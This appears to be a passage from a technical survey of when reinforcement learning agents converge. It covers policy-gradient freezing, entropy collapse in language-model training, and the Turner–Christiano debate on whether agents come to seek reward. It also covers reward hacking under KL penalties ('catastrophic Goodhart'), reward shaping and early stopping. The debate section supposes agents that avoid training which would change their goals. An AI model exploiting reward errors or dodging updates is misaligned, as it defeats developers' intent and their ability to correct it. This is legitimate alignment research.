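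Suppose the cart opens at the market for its first ten days and at the station every day after that. Reproducing this schedule from the beginning takes 11 internal states, ten to count the days at the market and one for all later days. From day 11 one state is enough, so the limiting size is 1. A cart that alternates between the two places forever always needs two states, so its limiting size is 2 and, by this definition, its behaviour has converged from the start.

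For example, suppose the market pays 1 euro a day, the station costs 1 euro a day, and performance is the next day's reward. If the cart's internal state doesn't record its location, the cart may be in the same internal state at both places, and the distortion is 2 for as long as this happens. If the internal state does record the location, the distortion is zero from the first day, before the cart has learned anything, so zero distortion doesn't mean that learning is over.

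Abel and colleagues prove that both limits exist. Neither quantity can increase over time or fall below a fixed minimum. Minimal size is a whole number, so it reaches its limit after a finite time, while distortion may only approach its limit. The result for distortion assumes that performance is bounded. Without that assumption, the difference in performance could be infinite at every time, and distortion would have no finite limit. Minimal size doesn't depend on reward, so its limit exists under any reward.

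Abel and colleagues leave open whether Q-learning with finite memory can converge in the classical sense, with its estimates approaching the true optimal values. The usual conditions require the step sizes to add up to infinity while their squares have a finite sum. Both can't hold here, because finitely many internal states allow only finitely many different step sizes. If the steps add up to infinity, infinitely many of them must be at least as large as the smallest positive step size, so their squares add up to infinity too. But these conditions are sufficient for convergence, not necessary. For instance, when rewards and transitions are deterministic, there is no noise to average out, so a constant step size is enough if the memory can store the correct values exactly.

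## The view that trained agents settle early, short of the optimum

An agent may stop improving long before it finds the best policy, even if it could in principle keep changing forever. An agent trained with policy-gradient methods learns from the actions it takes, so the more it favours one action, the less it learns about the others. Language models trained with these methods often improve quickly at first and then level off. Some AI safety researchers conclude that real agents never approach the optimal policies that convergence theorems describe.

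### How learning slows down

The simplest policy-gradient method is REINFORCE. Suppose the bandit version of the coffee cart uses it to choose between the station and the market each morning. As in the first section, the cart has a softmax policy with one parameter, called a logit, for each place. When the cart chooses a place that had probability p and earns r euros there, it raises that place's logit by αr(1 − p) and lowers the other by the same amount, where α is the learning rate. The difference between the logits changes by 2αr(1 − p).

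Let p be the probability of choosing the market and Δ the average extra profit the market brings. Averaged over both choices, the difference moves in the market's favour by 2αp(1 − p)Δ per day. The factor p(1 − p) is 0.25 when the cart is undecided and about 0.01 when p is either 0.99 or 0.01. The slowdown does little harm at 0.99, because the cart has nearly reached the best policy, but at 0.01 the cart almost always makes the worse choice. With α = 0.1 and Δ = 2 euros, a cart that followed the average update exactly would take about 270 days to get from p = 0.01 to p = 0.5, and about 25,000 days from p = 0.0001.

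### How one large reward can freeze an agent

Suppose the cart chooses the station with probability 0.1. One day it goes there and a film crew spends 1,000 euros. With α = 0.1, the difference between the logits moves by 2 × 0.1 × 1,000 × 0.9 = 180 in the station's favour. The probability of choosing the market falls from 0.9 to about 6 × 10⁻⁷⁸. Even if the film crew never returns and the market is still the better place, the cart will take more than 10⁷⁷ days on average to try the market again.

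Losing money at the station can't get the cart to go elsewhere either. Each update there is multiplied by 1 − p, where p is now the station's probability, so a loss of a million euros would change the difference by only about 10⁻⁷². An ordinary computer would round p to exactly 1, and the update would be zero.

Q-learning recovers from the same shock because it corrects its estimate of an action every time it takes that action. With a step size of 0.1, the film crew would raise its estimate for the station from 10 to 109 euros. If the station then paid 10 euros every day, the estimate would fall below the market's 12 euros after 38 days.

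The reward in this example is finite, and a smaller learning rate would have made it harmless: with α = 0.0001, the difference would have moved by only 0.18. A designer who knows the largest possible reward can choose a learning rate small enough that no single reward moves the policy far, but no constant learning rate guarantees this without a known limit on reward.

### Baselines, normalisation and clipping

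Designers rarely use raw rewards. Many subtract a baseline, such as the average reward so far, and call the result the advantage. Without a baseline, an ordinary day at the station raises the probability of choosing the station from 10 to 40 per cent, because 10 euros is positive. With a baseline of 11.8 euros, the cart's average profit, the same day lowers it to about 7 per cent. A fixed baseline makes updates less erratic without changing their average, but it barely reduces the effect of the film crew's visit, which still moves the difference by about 178.

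Normalisation does help. *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes how GRPO, a common algorithm for training language models, samples several answers to the same question, subtracts their mean reward from each reward, and divides the result by their standard deviation. If one of eight answers earns R and the others earn nothing, the mean is R/8 and the standard deviation is √7R/8. The successful answer's advantage is then √7, or about 2.6, however large R is. On its own, an advantage of that size would raise the cart's probability of choosing the station only from 10 to 15 per cent.

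The drawback is that the agent no longer learns how large a reward was. In the first section, a stranded train on one morning in a thousand made the station the better place on average. A cart that normalised rewards in groups of eight mornings would still learn to prefer the market, because the market does better in almost every group.

PPO limits policy changes by clipping. With a typical setting, it stops encouraging a successful action once the action's new probability exceeds 1.2 times its old one, so an action that started at 0.1 gets no further encouragement above 0.12. But the new and old probabilities are equal when a round begins, so clipping doesn't shorten the first step. If that step used the film crew's raw reward, the cart would still freeze.

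Clipping also restricts rare actions more than common ones. In one round, an action's probability can rise from 0.9 to 1 without reaching the limit, but from 0.001 to only about 0.0012. A variant called clip-higher raises the upper limit so that rare actions can gain probability faster.

### Loss of entropy in language models

For a language model, the state is the text so far and each action is the next token (a word or part of a word). Developers often train such models on problems whose answers a program can check. Researchers measure how random the model's choices are by entropy, the average of −ln p over the tokens it generates, where p is each token's probability. With two possible tokens, entropy is 0.69 at even odds, 0.056 when one has a probability of 99 per cent, and zero when one is certain.

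Cui and colleagues trained 11 open models, with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, on mathematics and programming problems. The reward was bounded because a verifier marked answers as correct or incorrect. When nothing was done to preserve entropy, it fell sharply at the start of training and continued towards zero, while scores rose quickly and then levelled off. On average, 73 per cent of the fall in entropy and 76 per cent of the improvement in scores occurred in the first 200 of 2,400 training steps. By step 800 the figures were 94 and 93 per cent.

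A simple formula fitted the results closely:

R = b − a e^H,

where R is the score on validation problems, H is entropy, and a and b depend on the model and the training data. When entropy reaches zero, the formula gives a ceiling of b − a. A fall in entropy from 0.5 to 0.1 raises the score by 0.54a, but using up the remaining 0.1 adds only another 0.11a.

Cui and colleagues trace the fall in entropy to the covariance between a token's log-probability and its advantage. Entropy falls when tokens that are already likely bring above-average reward, and it rises when unlikely tokens do. The covariance stayed mostly positive throughout training, so entropy kept falling. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) likewise finds that tokens with positive advantages are the main cause, and that entropy also depends on the clipping threshold, the diversity of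 the training data and the use of answers from older versions of the model. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports the same pattern outside mathematics and programming, in a training run for a search agent. Entropy fell from 0.188 to 0.070 over 250 steps, and the agent stopped exploring.

A model can have low entropy because it settled too early or because it found the best answer to every question, so experiments that slow the loss of entropy provide better evidence of early settling than low entropy alone. Cui and colleagues tested two ways of restraining the tokens with high covariance. Clip-Cov ignores the updates for a small share of these tokens, and KL-Cov penalises changes in their probabilities. verl's *Recipe* (2025), the guide to running these methods in the verl training library, gives average scores on seven mathematics benchmarks.

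| Method | 7 billion parameters | 32 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 38.6 | 45.8 |
| GRPO with clip-higher | 38.8 | 47.2 |
| Clip-Cov | 40.4 | 50.3 |
| KL-Cov | 40.6 | 52.2 |

When entropy levelled off under ordinary GRPO, entropy under KL-Cov was still more than ten times higher. The larger model's score of 45.8 was therefore well short of what it could learn. The difference was only 2 points for the smaller model.

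Other experiments show that more entropy isn't always better. *Not All Entropy Is Equal* (2026) compared several methods on models with 3 and 7 billion parameters and found none consistently best. One method, GTPO, drove entropy close to zero early in training, yet its models solved 61 and 71 per cent of the problems in MATH500, a standard mathematics test. *Quantile Advantage Estimation* (2025) warns that excessive entropy also makes learning unstable, and finds that clip-higher prevents the early collapse but not a later stall in performance. Researchers still disagree about whether a model must lose entropy to improve. *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* argues that designers can prevent the collapse by clipping more aggressively at the lower limit, which applies to actions that are losing probability.

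Performance can also collapse after a long plateau. In *Not All Entropy Is Equal*, the 7-billion-parameter model trained with Clip-Cov solved 60.8 per cent of MATH500 at step 3,600 but only 0.2 per cent at step 4,000. Its answers had grown until they hit the length limit, and the share that gave a final answer in the required format fell from 95.2 to 1.0 per cent. Because nearly every answer failed, the rewards were almost all the same, which left the model with little to learn from. It never recovered, and was stuck like the cart after the film crew's visit, although here the rewards were bounded.

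### Where returns to training level off

Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, used more than 400,000 GPU-hours to study how performance depends on the amount of training. They trained models mainly on mathematics problems and tested them on 1,000 problems held out from the training data, with 16 answers to each. They fitted the share of correct answers, R, with the curve

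R = R₀ + (A − R₀)/(1 + (M/C)^B),

where C is the computing power used, R₀ is the starting score and A is the ceiling. M is the amount of computing at which the model has made half of its total gain, and B determines how steeply the curve rises. For their own training recipe, ScaleRL, B was about 2. With that value, the model makes 90 per cent of its gain by 3M and 99 per cent by 10M, but it never quite reaches the ceiling.

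The longest run took 100,000 GPU-hours and 7,400 steps, on a model with 8 billion parameters. A curve fitted to the first half closely predicted the second half. The share of correct answers can't exceed 1, so the curve had to flatten somewhere, but it could have flattened at a much higher value. In a comparison of training recipes, ScaleRL had the highest ceiling, at 0.61.

The ceiling depended on how Khatri and colleagues trained the model. In one comparison, more precise arithmetic in the model's last layer raised it from 0.52 to 0.61, whereas repeated runs of ScaleRL differed by only about 0.02. Larger batches, longer answers and larger models also raised it. A recipe's ceiling therefore isn't necessarily the best that the model can do. Different ways of normalising the advantages made little difference, but this is weak evidence about unbounded rewards, because a reward for a correct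 answer can't produce a value like the film crew's 1,000 euros.

Performance can also settle on one test while still improving on another. With small batches, scores on separate benchmarks stopped improving early, while scores on the held-out problems kept rising.

Longer training can bring large gains if designers keep the policy from settling. Khatri and colleagues cite ProRL, a 2025 project that trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on a mix of reasoning tasks for about 2,000 steps and 16,000 GPU-hours. The trained model found ways of solving problems that the original model lacked, and it matched larger models on some benchmarks. ProRL used a KL penalty, controlled entropy and periodically reset the policy. Cui and colleagues used no such measures, and the last 1,600 of their 2,400 steps brought less than 7 per cent of the total improvement. The models and tasks differed, so the comparison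 is only suggestive.

### Turner's argument that convergence theorems do not describe real agents

Alex Turner, an AI alignment researcher, thinks the difference between trained agents and optimal ones matters for safety. Turner (2022) argues in *Reward is not the optimization target* that training with methods such as REINFORCE and PPO probably won't produce agents whose main aim is reward. An agent that receives reward for putting rubbish in a bin becomes more likely to repeat what led to the reward, such as recognising rubbish and picking it up. It need not come to pursue reward itself. If it later learns that pressing a button would also produce reward, it has no particular reason to press it.

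A convergence theorem seems to contradict this, because an agent that converges to the optimal policy must end up pressing the button if that brings the most reward. Turner replies that taking drugs on the other side of the world might be extremely rewarding, but people's learning doesn't force them to travel there and become addicted. They would have to try the drugs first, and sensible people choose not to. The optimal agents of Cohen and colleagues must try everything, but Turner thinks real agents won't, because that would be stupid. He concludes that convergence theorems "don't apply even a little—even in spirit".

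The policy-gradient formula supports part of this argument. If the probability p of pressing the button is exactly zero, the average update 2αp(1 − p)Δ is zero, however large the reward. In the comments, Turner considers an agent that has learned to collect raspberries, each worth a reward of 1, and now faces a maze with a blueberry worth 100. If the agent foresees that eating the blueberry would make it pursue blueberries instead, it may stay out of the maze. Because it stays out, it never receives the reward that would have changed it, and its policy settles below the optimum.

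Turner has also questioned what it means to train an agent "until convergence". The result may depend on which situations the agent meets and how often, and on whether the data or the training time goes to infinity first. An agent that could change its own training might set its learning rate to zero, which would violate the theorems' assumptions. Even where a limit exists, it may mean nothing in practice. In theory, the frozen cart will eventually return to the market, but the expected wait is far longer than the age of the universe.

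### Replies to Turner

Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, replied in the comments that training still selects for policies that earn more reward. If a system understands the world well, choosing whatever actions it expects to be rewarded will tend to earn more reward than trying to complete the task. He therefore expects gradient descent to favour reward-seeking over time.

Turner anticipated such an argument. If an agent gets reward only when it reaches a goal, and the goal is the only red object, then training favours reaching red objects as strongly as seeking reward. He adds that evolution selected for reproductive success without producing creatures whose main aim is to reproduce.

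Christiano answered that incomplete exploration would teach the agent to value the task over reward only if the two matched perfectly in practice, which he called "an extremely strong condition". Lukas Finnveden gave the example of an agent trained on human ratings. It can almost always do slightly better by working out which action people will rate most highly. Ordinary training would keep giving such an agent small incentives to seek high ratings, so it wouldn't have to discover a distant button.

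Steve Byrnes defended a weaker version of Turner's claim, that agents won't necessarily seek reward. An agent that came to care about the task early, while task and reward still matched, might deliberately avoid situations where the two differ. He also noted that training methods can favour one policy over another that earns slightly more. Richard Ngo agreed that an agent may acquire other goals before its training converges, though he thought Turner had stated his conclusions far too strongly. Jacob Cannell doubted the blueberry example. He argued that an agent able to predict how the blueberry would change it could also predict the reward of 100, and he would expect it to get the blueberry.

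Exploration is also a matter of degree. Khatri and colleagues normally used batches of 768 answers, so 7,400 steps would produce about 5.7 million answers. If a model had a one-in-a-million chance of trying some trick in each answer, it would almost certainly try it at least once. If the chance were one in a billion, the probability of trying it at least once would be about 0.6 per cent. Turner's argument is therefore stronger for behaviour that an agent almost never tries, or deliberately avoids, than for small variations on what it already does.

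To test the two views, researchers could train an agent on many tasks in which completing the task usually, but not always, brings the most reward. Occasionally, they could offer it a way to earn more reward without completing the task, after checking that it can predict the higher reward. The method would have to be new each time, because an agent can learn a particular trick without seeking reward in general. The researchers would exclude these trials from training and measure how often the agent chose reward over the task as training continued. Christiano's argument implies that this share will rise, while Turner's implies that it will stay low.

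## When a wrong reward has no maximum for training to reach

Training on a wrong reward can fail in two ways. It may converge to a policy that earns a high reward but does badly by the designers' standards, or there may be no best policy to converge to because some other policy always earns more, as in the cart's payout game. Which failure occurs depends mostly on how likely the reward is to contain very large errors.

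### The best policy under a KL penalty

Developers often train language models by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). They ask people to choose between pairs of answers, train a second network called a reward model to predict those choices, and then train the language model to earn high scores from the reward model. The scores contain errors, so developers usually subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model. For a given prompt, training tries to maximise

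J(π) = E[r(y)] − β KL(π‖π₀),

where y is an answer drawn from the policy π, r(y) is its score, π₀ is the starting model and β sets the strength of the penalty. The KL divergence here is the average of ln(π(y)/π₀(y)) over answers drawn from π, and its unit is the nat.

The best policy multiplies each answer's starting probability by e^(r(y)/β) and then rescales the results so that they add up to 1:

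π*(y) = π₀(y) e^(r(y)/β) / Z, where Z = Σ π₀(y) e^(r(y)/β).

To see why, solve the first equation for the reward, which gives r(y) = β ln(π*(y)/π₀(y)) + β ln Z. Substituting this into the objective gives

J(π) = β ln Z − β KL(π‖π*).

A KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two policies are identical. So π* is the only best policy, and its value is β ln Z. Suppose the starting model gives a plain answer with reward 0 90 per cent of the time and a detailed answer with reward 2 the other 10 per cent. The best policy gives the detailed answer 45 per cent of the time if β = 1, and 86 per cent of the time if β = 0.5.

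The formula works only if Z is finite. If Z is infinite, no rescaling can turn the weights into probabilities, and the objective has no maximum. A policy that uses the same formula but gives only answers that score at most m has value β ln Z_m, where Z_m is the part of the sum from those answers. As m rises, Z_m grows without limit, and so does the value.

### Large rewards at almost no cost

With a heavy-tailed reward, Z is infinite however strong the penalty is. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) call a tail heavy if, for every t > 0, the chance of a value above x exceeds e^(−tx) once x is large enough. They prove that if the starting model's rewards have such a tail, then for any target M and any ε > 0, some policy has an average reward above M and a KL divergence below ε.

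Their construction makes very high-scoring answers slightly more common. Suppose the chance of an error above x is 1/x² under the starting model. Answers with an error above 1,000 then occur once in a million times. A policy that gives them 1 per cent of the time, and otherwise answers as before, gains at least 0.01 × 1,000 = 10 in average reward. If α is the new share of these answers and q the old one, the cost in KL divergence is

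α ln(α/q) + (1 − α) ln((1 − α)/(1 − q)),

or about 0.08 nats. The same gain costs even less if the policy uses larger errors more rarely. The table compares this with an exponential tail, where the chance of an error above x is e^(−x).

| Error threshold x | New share of answers above x | Cost in nats if the chance is 1/x² | Cost in nats if the chance is e^(−x) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 0.60 | 9.7 |
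| 1,000 | 1% | 0.08 | 9.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.00015 | 10.0 |

Under the exponential tail, other policies can gain 10 slightly more cheaply, but none can do it for less than about 7.6 nats.

These policies bring almost no real benefit. In the last row, the model behaves as it did before training in 99.999 per cent of cases, so if an answer's true value lies between 0 and 1, the average true value can't rise by more than 0.00001. Kwa and colleagues show that the gain in true value also shrinks to zero as the KL divergence does when true value has no upper limit but has a light tail. They call this outcome "catastrophic Goodhart", after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. As x grows, the policies converge to the starting model, although their average reward stays at least 10 above the starting model's.

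The theorem applies to language models because the reward depends only on the finished text. The probabilities of whole texts determine each token's probability.

The theorem shows that such policies exist, but not that training will find them. With a fixed β, the objective favours policies that exploit the largest errors in every answer. A policy that gives only answers with errors above a million has a KL divergence of about 28 nats and a reward of more than a million. Kwa and colleagues therefore think reward and KL divergence would more likely both grow without limit, in which case their theorem does not determine what happens to true value. They consider catastrophic Goodhart more likely when developers keep adjusting β to hold the KL divergence near a target. The model can then increase its reward by making rare errors larger, and training does little to keep its other answers good.

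### When the penalty works

The reward is V + X, where V is an answer's true value and X is the error. The weight e^((V+X)/β) equals e^(V/β) times e^(X/β), so if V and X are independent under the starting model and Z is finite, the best policy favours high true value exactly as much as it would without the error. Kwa and colleagues conclude that when V and X have light tails and V has no upper limit, the average true value grows without limit as β falls to zero.

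This conclusion holds only if the tails are thinner than exponential, because Z must be finite for every β. Normal distributions meet this condition, but the exponential tail in the table does not, even though it also counts as light. If X has that tail and V is standard normal, Z is infinite when β is 1 or less, and at any larger β the best policy raises the average true value by less than 1.

Independence is the harder condition to meet, and Kwa and colleagues think real reward models violate it. In one of their examples, V is again standard normal, and X is normal with variance 4 when V lies between −1 and 1, and zero otherwise. Nearly all the highest rewards then come from errors, so selecting for them never raises the average true value above 1. They give the limit of this average as 0, but it works out to 1. They suspect this kind of dependence explains why Gao, Schulman and Hilton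 saw true performance fall when they optimised language models heavily against small reward models.

### What real reward models look like

Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in two open reward models, one based on Pythia 1.4B and the other called Starling 7B-alpha. Each model scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens, and Starling also scored 16,000 short texts written by the language model Llama 7B-chat. The scores were mostly close to a normal distribution. Starling's scores for random tokens were ambiguous but compatible with a light tail.

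Random samples rarely reach the extreme tail, so they also searched for token sequences that Starling would score highly. The best one scored 2.24, against an average of 0.33 for Llama's texts, and its probability under Llama was about e^(−1340). Using it 1 per cent of the time would add 13.35 nats of KL divergence from Llama and raise the average reward by only about 0.02. The search therefore found no way to gain much reward with little divergence, but it covered only a tiny part of the more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible sequences.

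More recent evidence is less reassuring. In *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model to attack a newer reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2, with token sequences that didn't have to make sense as text. After training with a KL penalty, the rewards had a much heavier upper tail than a normal distribution. But the theorem concerns the starting model's rewards, and a tail can be heavier than normal without being heavy in the theorem's sense.

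No real language model can meet the theorem's condition exactly, because a model with a finite vocabulary and a length limit can produce only finitely many answers. Some answer therefore has the highest reward, Z is finite, and a best policy exists for every β above zero.

That policy can still be bad. Suppose one answer in a million has a mistaken reward of 1,000 and all other rewards are close to zero. The best policy gives that answer more than half the time unless the penalty strength β is above 1,000/ln(1,000,000), or about 72. With β = 72, however, an answer that is better by one point becomes only 1.4 per cent more likely relative to another, so a penalty strong enough to stop the exploit would also stop nearly all useful learning.

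Errors need not be large to cause this kind of failure. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) treats the reward as a weighted average of true acceptability and a spurious feature. Suppose a model is at first equally likely to give a cautious answer, which people accept 90 per cent of the time, or a confident one, which they accept 50 per cent of the time. If the reward weights acceptability and confidence equally, it is 0.45 for the cautious answer and 0.75 for the confident one. With β = 0.1, training has a maximum to reach, at which the model gives the confident answer 95 per cent of the time, and acceptance falls from 70 to 52 per cent as the model approaches it.

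### Infinite rewards from unanimous preferences

A reward can also become infinite because of how developers infer it from people's choices. The usual method, the Bradley–Terry model, assumes that people prefer answer y to answer y′ with probability

1/(1 + e^(−(r(y) − r(y′)))).

A preference of 80 per cent then implies a reward gap of 1.4, and a preference of 99.9 per cent implies a gap of 6.9. If everyone prefers y, no finite gap is large enough. Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024) point out in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* that the best policy in that case never gives y′, however strong the KL penalty is.

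Unanimity is common in small samples. If 80 per cent of people prefer y, three comparisons will all favour it about half the time, and a single comparison is always unanimous. Training on a handful of comparisons can therefore push the probability of a reasonable answer towards zero. Unlike in the heavy-tailed case, the policy has a limit, but that limit reflects neither the penalty nor the remaining doubt about what people prefer.

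Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues think that ordinary RLHF partly avoids this problem by accident. Reward models usually fit the data imperfectly, particularly when developers regularise them, so their scores stay finite. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) lacks this protection because it trains the language model on the preference data without a separate reward model.

"A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences" proposes IPO, which uses an answer's average probability of winning as its reward, so the reward can't exceed 1. Suppose each answer is compared with y half the time and with y′ half the time, and people always prefer y. If comparing an answer with itself counts as half a win, the reward is 0.75 for y and 0.25 for y′. If the starting model gives both equally often, the best policy gives y about 1.6 times as often as y′ when the penalty weight β is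 1, and 148 times as often when β is 0.1. The penalty therefore still limits how far the policy moves from the starting model, even though the preference is unanimous.

### Bounded rewards

If every reward lies between 0 and 1, Z lies between 1 and e^(1/β), so a best policy always exists. Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) propose a bounded reward called Preference as Reward (PAR) in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*. PAR applies the Bradley–Terry formula to the difference between an answer's score and a reference answer's score, then averages the result over several reference answers. Raising a score from equal to the reference to one point above it adds 0.23 to the reward, while raising it from 10 points above to 1,000 points above adds less than 0.0001.

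Fu and colleagues used PPO to train Gemma2-2B, a small language model, with PAR, with seven other remedies, and with unshaped rewards. Without shaping, the reward model's scores kept rising while the quality of the answers collapsed. The table shows how often another language model, DeepSeek-V3, rated the trained model's answers above the starting model's on a standard test, adjusted for length.

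| Method | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Unshaped reward | 0.1% |
| Clipping to within one standard deviation of the mean | 0.0% |
| Averaging the weights of several reward models | 60.7% |
| Rescaling between the lowest and highest rewards so far | 67.0% |
| PAR | 70.8% |

Clipping also limits the reward, so a limit alone was not enough. This may be because the clipping limits depend on the mean and spread of the rewards, so they can move as the model finds higher-scoring answers.

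PAR still gives a higher reward for a higher score, so it doesn't correct the reward model's ranking. It also doesn't make the best policy safe in these tests. The KL coefficient was only 0.005, so the best policy could multiply the initial odds of one answer over another by e²⁰⁰. The benefit must therefore come mainly from how training proceeds. Fu and colleagues find that very large rewards make PPO's value estimates unstable, and that under PAR the incentive to keep raising a score fades once the score is high.

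The results on other models fit this explanation. Training on the unshaped reward also collapsed on Gemma2-9B and Llama3.1-8B, while training with PAR stayed stable. On Qwen3-4B, training did not collapse with or without PAR. The benefit was smaller with GRPO, which has no separate value network and already normalises rewards. PAR mainly kept the model good for longer and did little to improve the best version reached during training.

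Bounding a reward, like normalising it, hides its original size. In Kwa and colleagues' example, a stock-trading agent with clipped rewards has no incentive to prefer a large loss to a ruinous one.

### Other penalties

Zhang and colleagues keep the reward as it is and replace KL divergence with Rényi divergence. Rényi divergence of order a, for a > 1, is

(1/(a − 1)) ln E₀[(π(y)/π₀(y))^a],

where E₀ is the average over the starting model's answers. The power makes it expensive to raise the probability of a rare answer many times over. At order 4, the exploits in the table of costs above cost 7.7 nats at a threshold of 1,000 and 12.3 nats at a million, so the cost now rises with the size of the error. Zhang and colleagues prove that a cap on this divergence limits the gain in reward for tails such as e^(−√x), which are heavy but thinner than any power of x.

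Their experiments subtract β times the divergence from the reward instead of capping the divergence, but this objective still has no maximum when the reward is unbounded and heavy-tailed. A policy that gives only answers with rewards above x has a divergence of ln(1/q) nats at every order, where q is the starting chance of such an answer. For the tail e^(−√x), that divergence is √x, so the objective is at least x − β√x, which grows without limit as x increases.

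The experiments are still informative about training of limited length. Zhang and colleagues trained a language model with 1.5 billion parameters for up to 1,500 steps and made the rewards heavier-tailed by raising them to the 6th, 8th or 10th power while keeping their signs. With a KL penalty, scores from a stronger reward model not used in training rose and then collapsed. With Rényi penalties of orders 2 to 10, they usually rose and then levelled off. The attack on Skywork-Reward-V2 gave a similar contrast at orders 2 and 4. Both experiments used another reward model to measure quality, and that model may have errors of its own.

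### Stopping before the true reward falls

Designers can also end training before the policy gets close to a bad maximum. In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) work out when to stop in an MDP with finitely many states and actions. They represent each policy as a point whose coordinates are how often it takes each action in each state, with later steps discounted. The points for all policies fill a flat-sided shape whose corners are deterministic policies. A policy's value is the sum of its coordinates weighted by the rewards, so each reward function corresponds to a direction in which value rises fastest.

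In two dimensions, training resembles a walk across a room. Suppose the proxy reward used in training increases fastest toward the east, and the true reward increases fastest 40 degrees north of east. Both rewards rise as the walker heads east. Then the walker reaches a wall and can increase the proxy only by moving along the wall.

- If the wall runs 60 degrees north of east, the walker moves within 20 degrees of the true direction, and both rewards keep rising.
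- If it runs 60 degrees south of east, the walker moves 100 degrees away from the true direction. Each metre still adds 0.5 to the proxy but takes away 0.17 of true reward.

A designer who sees only the proxy doesn't know which side of east the true direction lies on. But if the angle between the two directions is at most θ, the true reward can't fall until the path turns more than 90° − θ away from the proxy direction. If the proxy rose by 1 per metre at first, it rises by less than sin θ per metre after that turn. With θ = 40°, training should stop when the rate drops below 0.64. Each new wall on the path of steepest ascent lowers the rate further, so the risk increases as training goes on.

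Karwowski and colleagues tested this on grids, random MDPs and decision trees. Without early stopping, true reward rose and then fell in 19.3 per cent of experiments. The rule prevented every such fall, but it lost on average between 10 and 44 per cent of the reward, depending on the environment. This is because it stops training as soon as any possible true reward within the angle could fall, even if the actual one would have kept rising.

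The guarantee also depends on a correct upper limit for the angle. In the comments on *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, a blog post about the paper, alignment researcher John Wentworth objected that the worst cases are proxies that seem accurate and then fail completely in new situations. For example, when the British offered a reward for dead snakes, people began to farm snakes. A co-author of the paper replied that two rewards can seem close on familiar behaviour and still be far apart by the paper's measure, which covers all states and actions. Such a proxy would have a large angle, and the rule would stop training early, but only if the designer knew the angle was large. Another commenter doubted that language model training resembles steepest ascent at all.

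For language models, Fu and colleagues suggest a simpler rule, stopping when the training reward levels off. In their tests with PAR, answers were still good around that point, so a developer could choose when to stop without repeatedly evaluating the model separately. The rule has no guarantee like the one Karwowski and colleagues provide. A model whose training ends this way has a fixed policy because its developers stopped updating it, and further training on the same reward could still change it.

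## The view that deployed agents should go on learning

Limited capacity can keep an agent's policy changing whether or not the changes help. Some researchers argue that these changes often help, because an agent too small to represent its world may earn more reward by continuing to adapt than by following any fixed policy it could store. If these researchers are right, developers who freeze an agent's policy at deployment give up reward, even if the agent had converged in training.

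### Problems in which the best agents never stop

*A Definition of Continual Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Precup and colleagues, 2023) calls a reinforcement learning problem continual if none of the best available agents ever stops learning. The definition starts with a set of base policies, called a basis. For a neural network, each setting of the weights gives one base policy. A learning rule selects a base policy after each new experience. An agent has stopped learning if, from some point on, it behaves like a single base policy.

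Suppose the coffee cart always earns 10 euros a day at the station, while at the market it earns 16 euros a day for 100 days, then 6 for the next 100, and so on. The cart can store only one number, an estimate of the market's daily profit, so it can't keep track of the date. Every evening its owner tells it what the market's profit was that day, even if the cart was at the station. The best fixed policy that uses neither the date nor the estimate is to always choose the market, which earns 11 euros a day on average.

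The cart now updates its estimate with a step size of 0.1 and goes to the market whenever the estimate is above 10. It takes 9 days to leave after the market's profit falls and 5 days to return after the profit rises again. These delays cost 66 euros every 200 days, so the cart earns about 12.67 euros a day. A cart with a calendar could earn 13 euros a day with a fixed policy and would have nothing left to learn. Whether an agent should keep learning therefore depends on what it can store as well as on the town.

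Whether a problem counts as continual also depends on the choice of basis. If the basis included the rule "update the estimate and go wherever looks better", the small cart would be following one fixed policy. Abel and colleagues prove that a continual problem stops being continual under some other basis, unless every available agent is either optimal or already in the original basis. But they argue that memory and computing power limit which basis a designer can use in practice.

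Limited capacity doesn't always make adaptation worthwhile, because recent rewards help only if they predict the next ones. If the market alternated daily between 16 and 6 euros, the cart's estimate would settle between 10.7 and 11.3. The cart would always choose the market and earn an average of 11 euros a day, the same as the best fixed policy.

Abel and colleagues tested a more favourable case, an environment that switched at random among ten MDPs, on average once every 1,000 steps. Two Q-learning agents each explored on 15 per cent of steps. Over 250 runs, the agent with a constant step size of 0.1 earned more on average than the one whose step size fell to zero. Abel and colleagues call this unsurprising.

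Their definition assumes that performance is bounded and that a best agent exists. In the payout game no agent is best, so it makes no sense to ask whether the best agents stop learning. *Rethinking the Foundations for Continual Reinforcement Learning* (Bowling and Elelimy, 2025) argues that the field's focus on optimal policies is itself at odds with continual learning.

### Why a deployed agent's situation changes

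Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026), in *Position*, apply the definition to deployed systems. Developers have usually trained agents first and then fixed their policies, as with the backgammon program TD-Gammon and the Go program AlphaGo. Behdin and colleagues argue that an agent should go on learning if it can't find an optimal policy with its capacity and resources, and if it still receives a trustworthy reward signal after deployment. They describe four sources of change:

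- *The agent's own actions.* A recommendation system that keeps suggesting the same kind of content can change its users' tastes.
- *Outside dynamics.* Demand varies with the seasons, markets shift and machines wear out.
- *Changing goals.* A company may change its priorities, and with them the reward function.
- *New situations.* Training can't cover everything the agent will meet, and an agent may treat a rare, very large loss as impossible because it has never experienced one.

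Continued learning helps less with new goals and rare disasters. An agent can't learn a new goal from the old reward, so someone has to change the reward first. It can learn about a rare disaster from its own experience only after the disaster happens.

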